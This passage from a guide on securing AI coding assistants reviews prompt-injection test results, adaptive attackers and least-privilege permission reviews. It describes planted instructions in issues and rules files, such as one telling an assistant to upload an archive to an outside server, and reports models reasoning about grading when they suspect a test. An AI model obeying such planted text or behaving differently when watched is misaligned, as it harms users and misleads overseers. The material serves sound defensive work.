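In practice, test runs are often not independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten planted texts, each tried 30 times. If the assistant responds to a given text the same way almost every time, the repeats add little information, and the test is closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten trials without a successful attack are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26% for other texts of the same kind. A report should therefore give the number of different texts and tasks as well as the number of runs.

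The same effect can make an attacker's position look better than it is. If the assistant always follows one text in a hundred and never follows the rest, the average rate is 1%, but an attacker who posts a single text 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not 63%. The attacker would need 100 different texts to get near 63%.

The rate may also change from one attempt to the next. It rises if the attacker learns from the failures, and falls if the maintainer notices a run of strange issues and blocks the account. If several attempts reach the assistant in one session, the earlier text may still be in the model's context when the later text arrives, so those attempts aren't independent either.

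### Fixed sets and adaptive testing

A fixed test set uses the same planted texts every time, which makes it good for comparisons. If the attack success rate on a large fixed set rises from 2% to 9% after a model update, and nothing else has changed, the update has probably made the assistant easier to mislead. But a fixed set can't show how the assistant would perform against someone who has studied its defences. If the set is public, the provider may even have trained the model on it.

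In adaptive testing, testers change the attack in response to the defence. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, and it can produce very different results. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* describes a 2025 experiment by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center adapted AgentDojo, an existing test environment for agents, to an updated model. It developed new attacks on one set of tasks, then tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

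The center held some tasks back, so the 81% can't be explained only by attacks fitting the tasks used to develop them. But the figure comes from one experiment and isn't a general failure rate for agents. According to the same article, Zhan and colleagues, also in 2025, used adaptive attacks to bypass all eight indirect-injection defences they evaluated.

The results of adaptive testing depend on the testers' skill, time and knowledge of the defence. A high attack success rate shows that a working attack exists, but a low rate could mean either that the assistant is robust or that the testers weren't very good. Adaptive tests by different teams are hard to compare for the same reason. An organisation needs a fixed set of attacks to check whether an update made its assistant more vulnerable, but it should also want adaptive testing when deciding whether to give an assistant access to production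 secrets.

Some tools automatically generate variations of a fixed set of attacks, which falls in between. The OWASP AI Exchange includes this step but says it mostly measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past detection. Such tools are widely available, so the Exchange gives the result little weight in estimating risk, especially for attacks with severe consequences.

### Testing requirements in AISVS

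AISVS requires parts of this procedure. OWASP's *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a working draft of chapter 11, includes several testing requirements. This table uses the draft's numbers, which may differ in version 1.0.

| Draft requirement | Level | What the assessor verifies |
|---|---|---|
| 11.1.2 | 1 | The organisation runs a version-controlled set of safety tests on every model update or release |
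| 11.2.1 | 1 | It evaluates models in high-risk roles against known attack techniques |
| 11.6.2 | 2 | It measures and documents the false-alarm rate of its detector for abnormal inputs |
| 11.8.2 | 2 | Hostile input, including prompt injection, can't override the security review of an agent's planned actions |
| 11.1.5 | 3 | Its evaluations check whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test |
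| 11.2.4 | 3 | It uses adaptive attacks to confirm that robustness hasn't measurably fallen between releases |

Agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, a problem that Requirement 11.1.5 addresses and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also raise. If an assistant ignores planted text only because the project looks artificial, its low attack success rate won't carry over to real work. This is another reason to use realistic projects and ordinary tasks.

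*The first real standard for AI security*, a blog post from April 2026, describes two requirements from the standard's chapter on input validation. Requirement 2.1.1 is to treat all external input as untrusted and screen it for prompt injection with a set of rules or a classifier. Requirement 2.1.2 is that system and developer messages must take priority over a user's instructions, even across several steps. These numbers may differ in the released standard. Beard, a consultant at the assurance firm LRQA, writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a summary of the released version, that the standard requires screening MCP servers' replies for indirect injection before they enter the model's context.

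As with the credential rotation schedule, an assessor could confirm that a classifier is in place without learning how well it works, so the organisation needs to measure attack success and false-alarm rates itself.

A test set could also satisfy the draft's requirement 11.1.2 and still miss the main danger, which is instructions hidden in an issue or a package's notes. The requirement's three examples of what the set should contain are red-team prompts, attempts to get past the model's safety training, and checks for forbidden content. None specifically concerns this kind of attack, called indirect injection. A buyer should therefore ask whether the provider's tests include it, and through which sources.

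The draft requires adaptive testing only at level 3, while OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. A company could therefore meet level 2 for its coding assistant without anyone having adapted an attack to the assistant's defences.

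## What have prompt-injection tests of coding assistants found?

The newest models resist almost all known attacks in standard test sets. But an automated attacker that has practised on the test tasks can still mislead them at least once in nearly every task. Both findings come mainly from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with their models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives separate figures for coding. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its injection tests on Fable, the version for general use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for the successor, which came out in November, so the figures below are for the previous version.

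### Low rates in the September system cards

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people try to mislead AI agents with planted text. It built a benchmark from the entries in partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Anthropic reports results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which cover coding, tool use, and operating a computer through its graphical interface. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking or deleting private data.

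The scores give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 did even better in coding, at 0.3% after 15 attempts. Its rate was 0.0% for tool use and 4.1% for graphical interfaces. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best model from another developer, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

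The comparison between developers is a little rough. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards but with Anthropic's general blocking classifiers on. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models as their developers offer them to the public, with or without extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out any model that had been a target in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This exclusion is fair, but it means that every score measures how well a model resists attacks people wrote for other models.

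OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it developed. Indirect attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, and direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time. The predecessor was also more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts the success rate of direct attacks on the predecessor at about 0.05%, and of indirect attacks on two sister models at 3.32% and 2.94%.

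OpenAI's figure for indirect injection is a single average, so it doesn't show buyers how Astra does in coding. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train Astra. In its separate tests of jailbreaks (users' attempts to get forbidden help), half the prompts came from an attacker kept out of training, but OpenAI describes no such precaution for the injection figures. Part of the improvement may therefore be resistance to GPT-Red in particular.

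Security vendors have the opposite incentive to model developers, since a high attack success rate advertises their skill. PromptArmor, for example, promotes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as having the leading attack success rates on models from every provider, and as the only known benchmark whose attacks have worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even if that is right, the benchmark tests long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, so its results are little evidence of how vulnerable coding assistants are.

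### Attackers that practise

Early benchmarks replayed fixed attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later built its adaptive experiment on one of them, AgentDojo (2024). Another, AIShellJack (2025), targets coding assistants with 314 attacks in rules files. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reused these attacks in *Aletheia* to test a permission-based defence. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that defences that passed fixed tests often failed adaptive ones. Anthropic cites their paper in warning that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security".

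For coding, Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then runs the trained attacker, unchanged, against the new models on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September, Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade, the second trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

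The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models had "thinking" switched on, so they generated some reasoning before acting. The probes in the last column are an extra safeguard that checks tool-call results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
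|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 3% to 91% because the attacker got better. Opus 5 had looked much safer than Fable 5.1 in the earlier result, but it did worse than Fable 5.1 against the stronger attacker. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 to a fifth, but they hardly changed the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. That number is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying.

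Fable 5.1's own result is hard to interpret because a different model answered many of the requests. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly involving hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This "fallback" happened for about 64% of the requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks were among those requests. Opus 4.8 must have followed the planted instructions in roughly nine out of ten of them. None of the attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

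If the 2,826 requests were independent and typical, dividing 3 by the number of runs would put Fable 5.1's true rate of successful attacks below about 0.1%. They probably weren't typical, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and a planted instruction to do harm often looks like hacking. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. For now, a developer who picks the newest model may get the older one's weaknesses in just the situations where resistance matters.

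Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a stress test, not a simulation of real attacks, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts may give them away. Both points are reasonable, but an outsider can buy the same assistant and practise on it in private, where no maintainer will notice the failures. They may still have to guess the target's settings. The risk to a particular company probably lies somewhere between the benchmark's 0.3% and the stress test's 57%.

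### Tests of the whole product

In Claude Code's default auto mode, an attack has to get past both the probes and the action classifier. Anthropic's coding figures cover only the probes, so they don't measure how the default product performs.

Anthropic's browser tests do include auto mode. Anthropic generated attacks against an older model and tried them on newer ones in 110 environments, ten times in each. Without the injection safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), while none succeeded with auto mode on. The test used Claude Cowork, a different product, but coding assistants also read web pages.

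According to the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect-injection scenarios ten times each on Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, and no attack succeeded. The blogger then reported a success rate of 60% to 80% against the same setup, in a small sample.

These results are consistent with each other. If the ten repeats of each scenario mostly gave the same outcome, the commissioned test amounted to about 72 trials, and with no successes in 72 trials, the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 4%. The test puts no upper limit on the success rate of an attack designed for this product. The small sample shows that such an attack exists but not how common it is. wunderwuzzi concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring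 it.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Several testers have measured Opus 5, so it illustrates the problem well. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported the model's score on an earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Test of Opus 5 | What the rate measures | Injection safeguards | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 72 scenarios | Each attempt | Auto mode | 0.00% | wunderwuzzi |
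| Gray Swan, earlier edition | At least one success in 15 attempts | Not stated | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gray Swan, September edition | At least one success in 15 attempts | None | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Browser use, 110 environments | Each attempt | None | 2.09% | Anthropic |
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | Each attempt | None | 2.68% | Anthropic |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Each attempt | Probes | 18.21% | Anthropic |
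| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | Each attempt | None | 90.93% | Anthropic |

A vendor could honestly quote any of these as the model's attack success rate.

Differences in the tasks explain some of the spread in results. In February 2026, coding looked safer than graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without safeguards, while a single attempt in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. The September Shade tests had the opposite result. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in graphical interfaces and in 9.26% or 56.87% in coding. In the Gray Swan benchmark, from the same month and company, coding was again safer.

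The attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. By the 200th attempt, the attacker in the graphical interface had succeeded 78.6% of the time against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, and 57.1% with them. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt. The attempts evidently weren't independent, and in some scenarios the attacker failed however often it tried. So a buyer can't reliably convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for many, and needs the developer to report both.

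Settings can change a score in either direction. Turning thinking off raised Sonnet 5's rate under the stronger attacker from 19% to 40% but lowered Opus 5's from 91% to 85%. Gray Swan also discovered that in earlier system cards, runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed. Anthropic corrected this in September, but anyone comparing the new figures with the old ones needs to know about the error.

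The reported rate rose even more for Fable 5. In June the agency Digital Applied (2026) quoted an attack success rate of 0.41% for coding from the model's first system card, for adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts is 9.70%. The fallback explains some of the increase, because Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests in the later test. But the rate for Opus 4.8 itself was only 2.09% in the June card, so something else, perhaps the attacker or the safeguards, must have differed too.

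The tests also define a successful attack differently. Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction. The Gray Swan benchmark counts irreversible harm, and PromptArmor counts outcomes such as stolen data or ransomware. Getting an assistant to add a greeting to a README could count under Anthropic's definition but not under the other two. Anthropic's coding tables don't include how often the assistant finished the developer's task or how often a safeguard raised a false alarm, so readers can't tell whether the lower attack success rates came with fewer finished tasks or more false alarms.

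### Tests and real use

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies say that methods for evaluating AI agents are still evolving, may be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. In their view, this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They recommend new benchmarks based on realistic deployments and ask organisations to share what they find.

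The agencies published this criticism in May, and the September results support much of it. Realism is difficult even for careful testers. In the browser tests, for instance, Anthropic chose environments where the model always encounters the planted text. This avoids counting runs that tested nothing, but a real assistant will often finish its work without opening the dangerous page. TechRepublic similarly notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach.

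The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently under test, and developers have seen signs of this. OpenAI checks models' written reasoning for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how they will be graded or monitored. It warns that a model with no failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. Anthropic found that during training, Mythos 5.1 mentioned grading more often in coding environments than in alignment-testing environments.

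These observations come from training and from tests of the model's own conduct, not from injection tests, so they don't show whether an assistant that suspects a test also ignores planted text more often. But models are trained on coding tasks with automatic checks, so they may easily recognise an injection test built the same way.

### Is the problem being solved?

Some results give reason for optimism. On the earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the harder September edition, it fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's rate for indirect injection fell to about an eighteenth of its previous level in one generation. The Decoder reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the model "may have solved" injection through the browser.

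In Anthropic's newer browser test in September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 environments with the injection safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. The success rate may therefore be zero for the protected product, but the model alone is still vulnerable to prompt injection.

Progress has also varied by test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The June coding figures showed an improvement, with a lower rate for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.

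Attack success rates can fall even if the NCSC is right that some risk will remain, and David C never argued that models couldn't improve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A test can't prove the NCSC right, but the stronger Shade attacker's results are the best evidence for its view. Against each of the four models in the table, that attacker succeeded at least once in 36 or more of the 40 scenarios, and still did so in 35 or more when the probes were used.

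The evidence supports the narrower claim that a stranger who pastes a known attack into an issue is now much less likely to succeed against the best models. That matters because most attackers are probably not very skilled. To cast serious doubt on the NCSC's view, a developer would need to show attack success rates near zero against a strong attacker that had practised on the new model itself, and to report results for every request, not just those the classifiers let through. Fable 5.1's 2,826 clean answers are promising, but don't meet that standard.

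## How are the permissions of a coding assistant reviewed?

A reviewer lists everything the assistant can use, checks whether its work requires each item, and removes access to anything it doesn't need. The aim is least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. A practised attacker can still mislead even the best models, and the assistant's permissions largely determine how much damage a successful injection can do.

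OWASP and the six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* give their advice on this in scattered pieces. Put in working order, it comes to six steps:

1. List what the assistant can read, write, run, contact and sign in to.
2. Compare each item with the assistant's task.
3. Remove what the task doesn't need and narrow the rest.
4. Give the remaining credentials an expiry date.
5. Log every later change to the permissions.
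6. Repeat the review when the assistant's tools or duties change.

### Listing what the assistant can reach

A coding assistant running on a developer's own machine can often reach everything the developer can. OWASP singles out credential stores, SSH keys (files that let someone log in to other computers), the settings of cloud services' command-line tools, and password files inside the project. Listing a password file in .gitignore doesn't protect it from the assistant, which reads the disk directly. The listing only makes Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, skip the file. Many assistants have their own exclusion list, and OWASP recommends adding such files to it.

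OWASP also recommends moving secrets out of the project folder and into a vault service or environment variables, which are values the operating system gives each program when it starts. A vault is usually the better choice because an assistant that runs commands can normally read the environment variables those commands receive, and OWASP warns that agents may pass them to outside tools without recognising them as sensitive.

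A reviewer can easily miss that permission to edit certain files is also permission to run commands. Most projects contain files that run automatically when someone installs, builds, tests or deploys the software. An assistant that can edit one of these files can cause commands to run later on a machine it can't access directly, perhaps with far more powerful credentials. The reviewer should therefore record write access to a build script as permission to run commands in the build pipeline. OWASP recommends treating every AI change to such files as security-critical.

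The list should also include connected tools. According to OWASP, a coding agent doesn't need email, payment or administrative tools. Some assistants start sub-agents to handle part of a task, and OWASP advises against letting these inherit all of the assistant's permissions and credentials.

An organisation with many agents may not know how many it has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry that ties each agent to its authorised roles. Someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry.

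### Deciding what the task needs

The six agencies recommend limiting an agent's access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes it needs. One of their examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. The assistant that fixes the date fault needs to read the issue, edit the project's files and run the tests. It doesn't need the developer's SSH keys or the company's cloud account. Other permissions can be narrowed rather than removed. For example, the assistant may need to push its work to the shared repository, but only to a separate branch.

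This step is harder for a coding assistant than for a calendar bot, because nobody knows in advance which files a fault will involve. Limits that are too tight stop the assistant from doing ordinary work and give its users a reason to switch them off. The agencies recommend deploying in phases. The organisation gives the agent little access at first, evaluates it continuously, and then widens or reduces that access. Developers will complain if the initial access is too narrow, but access that is too broad may go unnoticed until an attack.

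Reviewers also need to check permissions in combination. Access to private files and open network access may each be acceptable without the other, but an assistant with both could send the private files to a stranger. OWASP recommends blocking outbound connections whenever the current task doesn't need them.

### Why one review isn't enough

The agencies describe an imaginary company that lets an agent handle purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity, so nobody notices for some time.

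The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If part of a job needs extra rights, the agent should have them for that part only. For high-impact actions, the agencies want "just-in-time" credentials, which the system issues at the moment of use. A coding assistant could then hold a token for one repository for the length of one task. An attacker who stole the token would have little time to use it, but an injection that works during the task can still exploit any access the token allows.

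Operators should also log every change to an agent's identity or privileges and audit those logs for drift, the slow build-up of access that nobody decided on as a whole. The agencies recommend regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges but don't specify how often. For a coding assistant, adding an MCP server or moving from suggesting changes to merging them is probably a better trigger for review than a fixed schedule, because either can immediately change what the assistant is able to do.

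### Identity and credentials

Many coding assistants act under the name of the developer who runs them. The six agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a "distinct principal", with its own identity and its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Systems can then give the agent less access than its user has, and revoke that access without locking the user out.

Giving a coding assistant its own credentials also makes the logs more useful. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for signing in to online services, told NIST that investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent was responsible for an unauthorised action. Members of the group that wrote its submission report that private equity firms have AI assistants signing in to document and email systems with partners' credentials, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while signed in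 as human adjusters. In both cases the logs record the agent's actions as the person's own. These are anecdotes from people who work on identity systems, so they don't show how widespread the practice is. But the logs are just as ambiguous when a coding assistant pushes changes with a developer's personal token.

Building this doesn't necessarily require new technology. A July 2026 Internet-Draft published by the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, describes how to combine existing identity and authorisation standards for AI agents (IETF, 2026). According to the draft, many other efforts reinvent existing mechanisms. Internet-Drafts are proposals, and anyone can submit one.

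Even a good identity system can fail if it checks permissions only at start-up. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent receives broad access when it starts, and its permissions are not checked again. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can then use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation at every request, through a central service that makes these decisions. A coding assistant can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, so a check made at the first call may be out of date by the last. Someone may have withdrawn the developer's access in the meantime, or the assistant may have read an issue written by a stranger.

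The agencies also want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing privileges to other agents without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who passed it to whom. A coding assistant may be able to change its own privileges by editing files. Some products keep their settings in the project folder, where the assistant has write access, and a build pipeline's configuration may set the permissions of the agents that run in it. A reviewer should check whether the assistant can edit any file that defines its own limits. OWASP similarly says that an agent should not modify rules files without the developer's explicit approval.

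### The sandbox and the approval policy

People often confuse the sandbox, which limits what the assistant's commands can reach, with the approval policy, which determines when the assistant must ask before acting. Turning one on does not change the other, as the following table shows for an assistant that tries to read a private key outside the project folder.

| | Assistant must ask | Assistant doesn't have to ask |
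|---|---|---|
| **Sandbox covers only the project** | The user sees a request, and the sandbox can block the read even if the user agrees | The sandbox blocks the read, and the assistant carries on unattended |
| **No sandbox** | The key is safe only if the user refuses | The assistant reads the key |

In some setups, a user's approval lets a command run outside the sandbox. The setup in the top left cell then gives no more protection than the one below it, so the reviewer needs to check whether approval has this effect.

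For developer machines, OWASP recommends running agents in containers, restricted shells, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces, with an allowlist of commands and limits on processing power, memory and disk space. Production credentials and deployment keys should not be available in these environments. OWASP also advises developers not to enable auto-accept modes on unfamiliar or untrusted code. A developer who has just downloaded a stranger's project should therefore leave the approval prompts on, although this doesn't ensure that they will read them.

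The six agencies add that system designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide when an action needs human approval. Claude Code's auto mode is a borderline case. The developer or the organisation chooses the mode, but within it the classifier judges most actions. The classifier is separate from the model doing the work, which is better than letting that model judge itself. But its decisions are still judgements, so an organisation that wants a fixed rule, for example for deployments, has to set one.

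The main products rely on these two settings to different degrees. Claude Code's default relies on the classifier, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent relies on its firewalled, temporary environment and on human review. GitHub's agents that run on the developer's own machine depend more on approval prompts, so each Copilot product needs its own review. The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex doesn't cover MCP servers, so each connected server needs a separate entry in the review.

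Default settings also change between versions. An organisation that approved Claude Code when it asked before every edit may now be running it in auto mode without having decided to. The review should record the version and the settings in use, and the organisation should lock those settings centrally if possible.

### An example from the build pipeline

Suppose a public project uses an assistant to review changes that outsiders propose. It runs in the build pipeline, reads each change and posts comments. The maintainer set it up in a hurry, with a personal access token and the pipeline's usual secrets. OWASP has specific rules for such agents. They should have the minimum permissions, with no deployment keys and no write access to secrets, and should run in an isolated environment. They should need approval before they push code or modify the pipeline. A review along those lines might look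 like this:

| Permission held | Does the review task need it? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and the proposed change | Yes | Keep, as read-only access |
| Post comments | Yes | Keep; strip images and hidden links, which can carry data out |
| Approve changes for merging | No | Remove; a maintainer approves |
| Push code to the repository | No | Remove; if the team wants automatic fixes, use a separate job that waits for approval |
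| Edit the pipeline's configuration | No | Remove |
| Read the organisation's secrets, including the deployment key | No | Remove from this job |
| Run the contributor's code | No | Move the tests to a separate isolated job without secrets |
| Contact any server | Only the model provider and the code host | Allow those two and block the rest |
| Use the maintainer's personal token, which never expires | It needs an identity, but not this one | Give the assistant its own identity and a token that expires with the job |
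| Use the model provider's access key | Yes | Keep it out of the prompt and set a spending limit |

The assistant keeps four of its ten permissions in some form and has its own identity. If a contributor's text now misleads it, the most likely harm is a bad comment, such as praise for a dangerous change. Such a comment could still mislead a tired maintainer, and OWASP warns against replacing human review with AI review.

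OWASP also recommends filtering the title, description, comments and code of each proposed change before the assistant receives them, and logging everything the assistant does. The job should load its rules files from the project's main branch, where only maintainers can alter them, because the contributor may have edited the copies in the proposed change.

The review makes the assistant less convenient to use, because it can no longer fix a small mistake and merge the result by itself, and the team has to maintain a second job for the tests. A reviewer might reasonably leave more permissions in place for a private project that accepts changes only from employees.

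### What an AISVS assessor would check

OWASP's AISVS 1.0 covers permissions mainly in chapter 5, on access control and identity, and chapter 9, on orchestration and agents. A pre-release draft of chapter 9, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, turns much of the agencies' advice into checks. The numbers below come from the draft, and the released version differs in places.

| Draft requirement | Level | What the assessor verifies |
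|---|---|---|
| 9.2.1 | 1 | The system blocks privileged or irreversible actions, such as merging code, until a person approves |
| 9.3.1 | 1 | Each tool runs in its own sandbox with the least access its function needs |
| 9.4.1 | 1 | Each agent has a unique identity and doesn't reuse a user's credentials |
| 9.6.1 | 1 | Policies restrict which tools an agent may use and which values it may give them |
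| 9.6.3 | 2 | The system checks authorisation again on every call |
| 9.6.5 | 2 | The model never sees the secrets it needs |
| 9.6.6 | 2 | An action goes ahead only if both the agent and the person behind it have the right to it |

The sandbox and human approval are separate level 1 requirements, so a company can't use one to excuse the lack of the other. Level 2 adds that the approval request must show the complete action, and that the approval must apply to exactly that action, work only once and expire after a set time. Otherwise someone could get approval for a harmless command and use it for a different one.

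A credential proxy is one way to meet requirement 9.6.5 while still letting the assistant sign in to services. The model requests an action without including a credential, and a separate program adds the credential as the request leaves the sandbox. A misled model can still misuse the service during the session, but it can't reveal the credential because it never received it.

Requirement 9.6.6 addresses the confused deputy problem by checking the rights of the person behind a request. In the agencies' example of the insider and the firewall logs, the system would refuse because the insider has no right to delete them. The check helps much less with an indirect injection. A maintainer who asks the assistant to fix an issue has the right to edit the README, so the check would allow the edit even though the idea came from a stranger.

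OWASP's *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an early appendix to the standard, lists these controls for chapter 5: a central identity provider, signed tokens as proof of identity, and multi-factor authentication for high-risk operations. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, often a code on a phone. An unattended agent can't meaningfully supply one, so in practice the person who authorises the operation has to do it.

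Buyers should cite the released text of the OWASP standard, because a contract based on the draft could require something that the current wording doesn't. At level 3, the draft required agents' credentials to be rotated on a schedule and at any sign of compromise. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 mentions only the schedule, although OWASP may have moved the other condition elsewhere.

### Testing whether a permission is necessary

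Most of these checks leave the reviewer to make the hardest judgement, which is deciding which permissions a task needs. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues presented Aletheia, a tool that replaces part of this judgement with an experiment. It removes one permission, reruns the task, and checks whether the assistant still succeeds.

Aletheia examines the permissions that a project's rules file asks for. In the researchers' example, a developer wants to rename a function. The rules file also tells the assistant to upload an archive to an outside server first. The test then goes as follows:

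1. A language model translates the rules file into a list of precise permissions. The upload requires three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. Aletheia builds a sandbox that allows all three, along with the baseline access that the task itself needs. The assistant does the task there, and a fixed set of tests checks the resulting code.
3. Aletheia builds a new sandbox without one of the permissions, restores the project to its original state and runs the same task again. The assistant still sees the instruction to upload the archive.
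4. It repeats this for each of the other permissions, always starting from the full list. A file that asks for *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs, so this one takes four.

Aletheia classifies a permission as unnecessary if the code passes its tests both with and without it, and if removing it reduces what the assistant can reach. The second condition is needed because permissions can overlap. If the rules file also requested access to the whole project folder, the assistant could still read the archive after losing the specific permission to do so, and passing the tests would not show that the code can run without that access. Formally, *A₋ₚ* must be strictly smaller than *A*, where *A* is the set of operations that the full sandbox allows and *A₋ₚ* is the set allowed without permission *p*. Aletheia flags the file as suspicious if it finds even one unnecessary permission.

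The tests must come from outside the rules file, because a definition of success in that file could include the upload as part of the job.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on the 314 attack files of AIShellJack and on 85 harmless files, 80 of them from real projects. Aletheia flagged all 314 attack files and three of the harmless ones (3.5%). On the harmless files, a test took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which makes it cheap enough to run whenever someone proposes a change to a rules file.

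These figures are impressive, but every run used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same small task, renaming one function. Renaming a function requires almost no access, so nearly any extra access a file requests is unnecessary. A harder task that requires network access and credentials, such as publishing a new release, would test much better whether Aletheia can separate good requests from bad ones. The attacks were also a fixed set, which has the same weaknesses here as in injection testing, and they came from an earlier paper that shares two authors with Aletheia.

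False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in the test. The test included only 85 harmless files, so the true false-alarm rate for similar files could be as high as about 10%, rather than the measured 3.5%. Almost all rules files in use are also presumably harmless. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a 3.5% rate would produce about 35 false alarms for each real attack. Shi and colleagues say an unnecessary permission doesn't prove bad intent, since a file may request something that is useful in other tasks, so a flag is only a reason for someone to read the file.

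Aletheia also can't detect misuse of access that the task already has. If the baseline lets the assistant edit any file in the project, a rule to add a greeting to the README requires no new permissions, so there are none for Aletheia to remove. The same is true of a rule to write weaker code in a file the assistant is supposed to edit.

A reviewer could still use the method on the permissions an organisation has granted, by removing one at a time and rerunning a set of typical tasks. Two of the researchers' warnings would apply. First, a failed run doesn't prove that the assistant needed the missing permission, because it may have failed for another reason. Repeating the run would help to show which. Second, permissions that can be removed individually may not be safe to remove together. For example, an assistant with two editing tools can do without either one, but it needs at least one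 of them. The reviewer would therefore have to remove all the permissions that seemed unnecessary and rerun the tasks.

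## Can permission limits hold when the model has been misled?

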